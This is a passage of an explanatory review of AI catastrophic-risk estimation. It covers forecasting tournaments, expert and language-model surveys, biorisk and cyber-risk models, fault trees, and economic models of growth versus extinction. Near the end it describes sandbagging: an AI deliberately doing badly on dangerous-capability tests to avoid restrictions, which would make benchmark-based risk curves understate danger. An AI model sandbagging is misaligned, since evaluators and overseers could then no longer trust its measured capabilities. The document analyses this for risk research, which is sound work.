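By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 7 to 20 percent chance to the scores that AI systems later reached on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while specialists had given 21 to 44 percent. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and specialists 8.6 percent. Both groups had been too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated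 AI.

The tournament data don't show that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction as well. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had no clear relationship with the risk they assigned to AI or to anything else. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. That rule works for test scores, but it can't be applied to extinctions because they have no trend to extend.

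Underestimating the pace of AI progress can explain only part of a low estimate of risk. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report expected the kind of system it considers dangerous to be feasible by 2070, and still estimated a low overall risk.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it surveys the same people every few months. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, of whom 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. Repeating questions lets researchers track how participants change their minds, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* contains the first such update, on AI's impact on society by 2040.

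The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines catastrophe as an event, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. Panellists considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probabilities.

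| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures imply rough hazard rates. In the rapid world, the risk is about 0.21 percent a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.11 percent a year after that. In the slow world, it is about 0.05 and 0.02 percent. The median expert may be a different person for each figure, so the second digit means little. The yearly hazard is four or five times as high in the rapid world, and in both worlds it falls after 2050, as it would if experts thought the transition to advanced AI was the most dangerous period.

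This is the closest any of these surveys comes to a risk curve, because it varies AI progress while keeping the same panel. However, it has only two points, and it does not quite measure the effect of slowing down. Forecasters who imagine slow progress may also imagine a reason for it, such as a technical dead end or strict regulation, and that reason could itself affect the risk. Many panellists did explain the link causally, saying that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would reach the 10 percent threshold, because smaller ones would provoke protective measures first.

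To combine the two columns into one overall risk, a modeller would need the probability of each world. LEAP's first report gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the best match. A panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 of every 100 colleagues to call it rapid, would also answer 23 percent. Readers pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected the wording.

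Definitions of catastrophe also vary widely. The LEAP experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened by 2050, would come by 2031, which implies a roughly 15 percent chance by that year.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sounds far more alarming. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. For 18 of 24 AI risks, its 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10 percent. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If they all described the same few events, the chance could be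 as low as 10 percent. The two panels can both be right only if the 18 risks overlap heavily.

### Do expected speed and expected risk move together?

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" from any cause, not only AI. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033. People who think the risk is negligible rarely go to such a meeting, so the results reflect the opinions of people who work on the problem and don't represent AI experts in general.

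The survey also found that people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, though the correlation between date and risk was weak (r = −0.25). Differences in dates account for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

The true relationship among experts could be stronger than the correlation in this sample. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has little reason to attend a summit on existential risk unless they also think AGI will be very dangerous. The summit would then attract few people who expect AGI late and worry little about it, and their absence would weaken the correlation.

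Even a strong correlation between people's AGI dates and their risk estimates would not show that faster AI is more dangerous. Suppose one person expects AGI in 2029 and gives a risk of 50 percent, another expects it in 2033 and gives 25 percent, and a third expects it in 2041 and gives 10 percent. The correlation is −0.94, but all three may believe that the risk depends entirely on how hard it is to make AI systems safe, and not on the date. Now suppose that three people all expect AGI in 2033 and disagree about the risk, but all think a ten-year delay would halve it. Their answers show no relationship between date and risk, although all three believe in a steep risk curve.

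Opinions can correlate across people because of common reading, a common social circle or a generally anxious temperament. A risk curve describes how the danger in one world would change if AI arrived sooner or later, so to elicit one, a survey has to ask each person about more than one speed of AI progress, as LEAP did.

### Turning many answers into one

Suppose three experts give probabilities of 0.1, 5 and 75 percent. Their mean is 26.7 percent and their median is 5 percent. Some forecasters prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the cube root (for n people, the nth root):

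(0.001 × 0.0526 × 3)^(1/3) = 0.054

Odds of 0.054 correspond to a probability of 5.1 percent, which is close to the median here only by coincidence, as the table shows.

| Three estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 75% | 26.7% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 0.0001%, 5%, 75% | 26.7% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 95% | 33.4% | 5% | 9.1% |

In the second row, the most sceptical person's estimate is a thousand times lower. This barely changes the mean and leaves the median unchanged, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds to a tenth of its former value. A single answer of exactly zero, which some of the AI researchers gave, would reduce the geometric mean to zero and still leave the median unchanged.

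The best way to combine forecasts depends on why people disagree. If one of the three experts is right about the world but nobody can tell which one, each should get a weight of one third, and the mean is correct. If all three are making noisy guesses from the same evidence, the extreme answers are probably mistakes, and a method that discounts them will do better. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. But those questions were resolved within three years, and respondents seldom disagreed about them as fundamentally as they do about extinction.

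In the AI Impacts survey, the median probability of catastrophe was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent. A government that multiplies the probability by the size of the loss would value safety measures about three times as highly if it used the mean instead of the median, even though both figures come from the same responses.

### Asking language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the first AI Impacts question. Kauk asked each model five times for a probability, a range and the most likely cause. The median probability was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of models gave probabilities between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, whereas the middle 90 percent of the AI researchers had ranged from 0 to 70 percent. In 88 percent of answers, the most likely cause was loss of control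 over AI.

The typical estimate rose from 7 percent for the cheapest models to 13 percent for the most expensive, which are usually more capable. Estimates from newer models were closer together but no higher. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, though it raised the top of the range.

The models may agree because they learned from the same sources. Developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and 18 percent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The large sample does not help much. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, the average of 241 models would be about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

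So the 10 percent is good evidence of what people have written about AI risk and of how developers train models to talk about it, but very weak evidence about the risk itself. The higher figures from expensive models might reflect better reasoning, or equally a more thorough memory of the literature or a different style of training. To find out, Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates track measured capabilities and whether they persist when developers keep published estimates out of the training data. The models' answers could also feed back into surveys, because some future respondents will have asked a chatbot about AI risk and heard a consensus that does not exist among human experts.

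## Risk models for particular harms at stated capability levels

Some researchers ask how likely a particular harm, such as an epidemic, would be if AI systems had specified capabilities. Respondents then don't have to imagine both the AI and the disaster, as they do when a survey asks about catastrophe in general. Answers at several levels of capability form a rough damage function, and experiments can test parts of it.

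### Epidemics

The largest study of how language models might help people use biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants gave a baseline estimate, then considered thirteen results that AI tests might produce by early 2026, and finally some safeguards.

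The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimated risk was 1.25 percent, but safeguards lowered it to 0.4 percent, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. With these safeguards, developers keep their best models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and stop users from getting around the models' restrictions, and governments require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

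Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match them in April 2025. If the survey answers are taken literally, the median expert's forecast for 2028 should have risen fivefold within months.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not react that way. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the test. Their median was again 0.3 percent, even though the definition now included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The two surveys used different samples, and some respondents may not have heard about o3. People answering a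 conditional question may also take the test result as a sign that AI in general has advanced further than they expected, and so find the same result less alarming when it comes without those wider advances.

Parry and colleagues ran their survey alongside a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus, some with only internet access and others with language models as well. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Virologists overestimated the most, predicting 30 and 40 percent.

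The trial did not rule out a benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Still, models that matched top virologists on a test had not made novices much better in the laboratory. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2 percent.

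The forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. The table puts their answers beside those from the 2025 study.

| Survey | Condition | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, experts | Baseline | 0.3% |
| 2025 study, experts | AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% |
| 2025 study, experts | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 2025 study, experts | The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |
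| Trial survey | 5% of novices with AI succeed | 0.3% |
| Trial survey | 25% succeed | 0.7% |
| Trial survey | 50% succeed | 1.3% |

The last three rows are the closest thing to an estimated damage curve for AI. They lie almost on a straight line, with each extra percentage point of novice success adding about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk. That slope is a sensitivity parameter. A trial can measure novice success, unlike a general capability index, but the risk is still a matter of opinion. Forecasters expected 11 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a 2030 trial, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.4 percent on this line.

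In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti builds a similar estimate from historical cases, base rates and expert judgement. He supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make pathogens as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. He puts the expected harm at 12,000 extra deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and about $8 million per statistical life.

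Righetti's model, like DICE, covers every step from an input to a monetary loss. A gain of 10 percentage points adds 0.85 points of yearly risk in his model, but only about 0.2 on the forecasters' line. Part of the gap arises because his conditions include help with planning and a harder biological task. The rest comes from disagreement that can't be resolved with either method.

### Fault trees and event trees

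Both estimates include few steps between a capability and an epidemic. Engineers developed a more detailed approach to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree, which Barrett and Baum applied to AI, then traces one of those failures back to its causes.

Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor. The event tree then asks whether the emergency cooling works. In the fault tree for that question, the cooling fails if both of two pumps fail, or if a valve sticks. For independent causes A and B, the rules are

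P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

If each pump fails 5 percent of the time, both fail 0.25 percent of the time. With a 0.75 percent chance of a stuck valve, the emergency cooling fails about 1 percent of the time. The core therefore melts in this way about once in 100,000 reactor-years. Engineers can estimate a figure that small because pumps and valves fail often enough to leave records.

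The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that it had greatly understated its margins of error. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979.

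Two months later, a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Even with 100 reactors running, the study's figure implied only a 2 percent chance of a core melt in any four-year period. One accident can't establish a rate, but it made the low figure harder to believe. The accident involved a small leak and operator errors, which the study had ranked among the main dangers, so its account of how accidents begin held up better than its numbers.

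The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan showed the danger of assuming that failures are independent. One tsunami knocked out backup power for several reactors, and three cores melted. In the example above, a flood that disabled both pumps would make the 0.25 percent figure useless.

### SaferAI's chain from test scores to losses

The research group SaferAI has adapted these trees to AI misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

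Analysts begin by choosing a scenario, defined by a type of attacker, a target and a method. The categories that SaferAI mentions for cyberattacks would produce 560 combinations. The team used past incidents, plausibility and the advice of security experts to narrow the choice, and then broke each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly harm = N × A × P × D

Expected annual harm is N × A × P × D, where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the damage from a success. P is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, given success at the previous steps. With 50 attackers, 10 attempts each, a 2 percent chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the harm would be about five times as high.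 Modest help with several factors can therefore increase harm more than a large improvement in one.

The team then sets baseline values for a world without AI, using incident reports, case studies and expert review. To test the review, it falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

The team accounts for AI by linking each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Its cyber models use Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks about five from each benchmark. For each chosen task, experts imagine an AI system that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and estimate what the factor would be if attackers had that system. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value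 lies in that range. After a group discussion, they answer again. The team then joins the answers into a curve for each factor, showing how it changes with benchmark performance.

SaferAI needed about 50 sets of estimates from each expert to model a single ransomware scenario. It approached 43 specialists and 9 took part, so human experts covered only that scenario. For the others, the team had a language model play five invented security specialists. When both groups estimated the same scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6 percent on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent.

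Finally, the team turns each estimate into a probability distribution and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. For a quantity with lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b, the mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6

If an expert's distribution for the number of attackers runs from 10 to 60 and peaks at 20, its mean is 25. Each simulation run picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that person's distributions and calculates the total. An expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest, and mixing experts within a run would hide that.

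In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated total risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. It was significantly higher still if AI could reliably complete every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

The method lets analysts read the risk from a new AI system off the existing curve without questioning the experts again. But the curve ends once AI can do every task in the benchmark, so fast progress makes it obsolete. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, which some attacks require. Virology gives another reason for caution, because the mistake there was in the step from test scores to practical help, and SaferAI's models support that step with expert opinion alone.

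### Bayesian networks and thresholds

SaferAI calculates risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the odds of another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when a risk has become intolerable. Most AI developers that have published thresholds for cyber risk define them by capability, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Jackson and colleagues would define the threshold as a probability of harm instead, and track how close the world is to it.

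A network can represent a shared cause directly, whereas a forecaster using a chain of premises has to adjust for it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a criminal group has expert-level help from AI. The group has a 60 percent chance of getting past each of two defences with that help, and a 10 percent chance without it. Each defence fails 20 percent of the time overall, so a modeller who treated them as independent would put the chance that both fail at 4 percent. The actual chance is 0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.1², or 8 percent, because the same help works against both.

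Analysts can also use the network to update probabilities after an event. If the group gets past the first defence, the chance that it has expert-level help rises from 20 to 60 percent, and the chance that the second defence also fails rises from 20 to 40 percent. A new benchmark score or incident report can change the estimate in the same way.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares the two projects. SaferAI follows particular attacks in detail, while Jackson and colleagues map the wider system, including defences, and ask whether that system has crossed a threshold. The wider map needs more data. A standard network also can't represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other, because its arrows can't form a loop.

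Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. They propose no definitive threshold and acknowledge that society has to decide what is intolerable. A network might put the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss at 2 percent, but whether that is too high is a value judgement.

### Written scenarios and an insurer's loss model

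All these methods start with a harm that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about harms that nobody has thought of. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts who rely on the historical record see only the first kind and may conclude that nothing worse can happen.

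Their remedy is to have one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The teams publish the results and start again with a new scenario. The US government already requires terrorism insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a radioactive bomb in Atlanta.

The simplest version of their loss model is the compound Poisson process, which insurers use for rare, expensive events:

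X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the random number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ a year and the average loss is m, the expected loss over t years is λtm. With a rate of 2 percent a year and an average loss of $50 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. But most years have no loss and a few have very large ones. If the loss from each catastrophe follows an exponential distribution, the standard deviation for a single year is $10 billion, ten times the expected loss. An insurer, or a government that has to pay for the damage, needs to know that spread as well as the average.

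A detailed story gives underwriters something specific to assess, and it can reduce exaggerated fears by showing how many things would have to go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to be independent so that the people who invent a disaster do not also judge its probability.

It is hard to estimate a whole category of risk from a single scenario. An attack on a particular street on a particular morning has a probability close to zero, so underwriters have to decide which details matter and which stand for many similar cases. Each new scenario also raises the total estimated risk unless they lower their estimates for the others. Underwriters can estimate the cost of a bombing from property values and medical bills, but they have no comparable records for an AI catastrophe. Scenarios could therefore be more useful for finding neglected dangers than for producing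 reliable probabilities.

### Coverage, dependence and validation

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they examine a handful of scenarios, which cover a small part of what could go wrong. Analysts can use a lower bound to find important dangers or compare safeguards, but it is much less useful for declaring a system safe. Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

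Modellers also struggle to represent how the parts of a scenario depend on one another. Five factors have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten factors have 45. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Correlation affects the uncertainty as well as the estimate. Suppose that each of SaferAI's four factors could easily be three times too high or too low. The typical error in the total is a factor of 9 if the errors are unrelated, because they partly cancel, but a factor of 81 if they all go in the same direction. Estimating all the correlations would take data that nobody has, so the workshop paper suggests keeping models small.

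These models are even harder to validate, because the disasters that matter most have not happened and the models exist to help prevent them. Modellers can still test individual links, as the Active Site trial did when it showed that forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help novices. One of SaferAI's models predicts that ransomware groups will each launch many more attacks once AI can do every task in BountyBench, and the team expects the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. If no such increase appears, the model is probably wrong, but an increase may also have causes other than AI, since attackers, defenders and AI systems are all changing at once.

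The workshop paper also recommends building several models on different assumptions. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ by a factor of ten, yet both models might rank the same safeguard as preventing the most harm. That would be some evidence for the ranking, provided the models did not rely on the same experts or benchmarks.

### Adding the curves together

Expected losses can be added together even when the events are related. If AI adds $100 billion a year in expected harm from epidemics and $20 billion from cyberattacks, the total is $120 billion, as long as no event is counted twice. Cyber models already measure losses in dollars, and deaths can be converted to dollars using a value of a statistical life.

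The inputs are harder to combine. One curve depends on novices' success in a laboratory and another on performance on hacking puzzles, so a modeller who wants to estimate the total risk from AI in 2028 has to forecast both scores together. Such forecasts are possible but have a wide margin of error. The sum would also leave out every harm for which nobody has drawn a curve, so it would not measure the total risk, though it could help a government compare safeguards across several dangers.

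It also would not be a probability of existential catastrophe. Extinction would kill about 80,000 times as many people as an epidemic that kills 100,000, and a risk curve for the epidemic does not determine how likely extinction is. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risk when extreme losses dominate, and they recommend modelling such losses separately. Weitzman's problem therefore still applies to the most extreme losses, for which there is the least evidence.

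Murray and colleagues believe that their method could extend to loss of control, in which AI systems themselves act against human interests. An analyst could still describe a chain of events and ask experts about each step, but would have no record of past cases and no baseline, since the harm cannot occur without AI. Nobody has compiled an equivalent of the widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques in cybersecurity. The model would also have to account for intent as well as capability. Researchers modelling misuse can study how many criminals there are and what they want, but in a loss-of-control model the intent would have to come from the AI system, and capability benchmarks do not measure that.

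The test scores might also be misleading, because an AI system that wanted to avoid restrictions could deliberately do badly on dangerous-capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of sandbagging would outweigh every other uncertainty if they added it to their models. Unlike a criminal's plans, an AI system's own aims could change its benchmark score. A curve based on test scores might then show a low risk for the most dangerous systems, so before relying on such a curve, evaluators would need good evidence that a system is doing its best on the tests.

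## Economic models that weigh growth and safety spending against extinction

Even with a reliable estimate of the risk, people would still have to decide how much of it to accept in return for faster growth or longer lives, and how much to pay to reduce it. Economists approach both questions by putting consumption and extinction into a single measure of welfare. To do this, they need a rate of exchange between consumption and survival, which they usually take from the value of a statistical life.

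### How long to run a dangerous AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked through the simplest case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Suppose an AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, but also creates an extinction hazard of δ a year. Society chooses T, the number of years to run it. Humanity survives with probability exp(−δT), and consumption per person then stays at c = c₀ × exp(gT) for good. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at the start. If N people discount the future at a rate ρ and get utility u(c) each year, and death has a utility of zero, expected welfare is

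W = exp(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c)

Running the AI a little longer lowers the chance of survival, which costs each person δ × u(c). It also raises consumption, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. At the best stopping point the cost equals the gain, so

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should run the AI until that value has risen to g/δ. The population size (N) and the weight on future years (ρ) cancel out, so neither affects the answer.

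Jones estimates today's v from the value of a statistical life, which American regulators put at around $10 million. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so each year is worth $250,000, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. The value of a year rises as people get richer, because they enjoy life more and each dollar matters less to them.

If the AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a hazard of 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v climbs from 6 to 10. With log utility (γ = 1) and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) is 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4. Consumption is then 55 times as high as today, which takes 40 years. The hazard adds up to 0.4 over those 40 years, so the chance of extinction is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33 percent. For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

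If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the best choice is never to switch the AI on. Switching it on is the better choice only if the hazard is below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year.

For higher risk aversion, Jones uses the utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

and picks the constant ū so that v is 6 today. With γ = 2, this gives u(c) = 7 − 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1. The value of a year now reaches 10 when consumption is only 11/7, or 1.57, times today's level.

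| Yearly hazard | Risk aversion (γ) | Years running the AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Log utility also has the strange implication that the planner accepts a higher total hazard as the AI gets safer. The total is 1 − 6δ/g, which rises as δ falls. If engineers cut the hazard from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent, the planner would run the AI for 940 years instead of 40, and the chance of extinction would rise from 33 to 61 percent. With γ = 2, the same improvement lowers that chance from 4.4 to 2.6 percent.

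### Infinite wealth and longer lives

The gap between γ = 1 and γ = 2 arises because utility is bounded when γ = 2, so no amount of consumption can raise it above a ceiling. With γ = 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and even infinite consumption could only raise it to 7. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5. Log utility (γ = 1) has no ceiling, so a large enough gain in consumption can justify almost any risk of extinction.

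Jones's second model uses this to judge a singularity, an extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. The AI now carries a one-time risk p of killing everyone, and otherwise it raises growth permanently. For γ = 2, welfare per person alive today is

W = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

where r is the rate of time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones sets r at 2 percent, including a death rate of 1 percent a year. Without AI, the economy grows at 2 percent and W is 350 − 25, or 325. With 10 percent growth it is about 342, so the AI is worth having if (1 − p) × 342 is more than 325, which means a risk below 4.9 percent. With infinite consumption W is 350, and the limit rises only to 7.1 percent.

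Suppose that AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years. Then r falls to 1.5 percent, 7/r rises from 350 to 467, and W is 458 with 10 percent growth. The acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra wealth can add at most one unit of utility to a year of life, while an extra year adds six or seven.

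| What the AI delivers | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth, half the death rate | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or lower, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

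Part of the benefit from lower mortality comes from having extra people. The model holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones therefore tries another case, in which the same number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

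Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that r is 0.55 percent without AI, the acceptable risk for a singularity with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to about 3 percent, because the future that could be lost counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, r drops to 0.05 percent and the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. It would be unwise to rely on that result, because the calculation divides by a number close to zero. A half-point change in mortality makes the future with AI look about eleven times as valuable as the one without it.

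In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the LessWrong writer harsimony (2024) objected that an AI able to double lifespans would probably change birth rates too. If it raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 percent when the planner adds up everyone's welfare, 36 percent when the value of a bigger population rises only with its logarithm, and 8 percent when that value levels off faster still. The acceptable risk can therefore vary more than sixfold depending on how much it matters to create additional people, which is a disputed question in ethics.

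In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Someone who expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 400 with it raises their life expectancy by taking the gamble, as long as the risk of death is below 90 percent. Bostrom's models also allow for discounting, progress in safety and the falling value of each extra year, and he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The argument gets much weaker if future generations count, because they would lose everything in an extinction but would gain little from a cure that arrived a few decades before they were born.

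### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks what society should pay to make it safer. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. But if a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

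In the model, a typical person has income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of T years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where V is the utility of the rest of life and β discounts it to the present. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition

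u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility lost by spending the last dollar on safety. The right side is the reduction in risk from that dollar, multiplied by the value of the life it might save.

To get numbers, Jones has to assume how risk responds to money. He chooses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−ax)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and a measures how well spending works. In the baseline δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is one half, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. One year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, two years' GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of money gets it below 0.5 percent. The risk arrives after ten years, γ is 2, and future generations count for nothing. A life is worth 180 years of consumption today, or about 120 after allowing for ten years of ageing and discounting.

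With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. The best spending level falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

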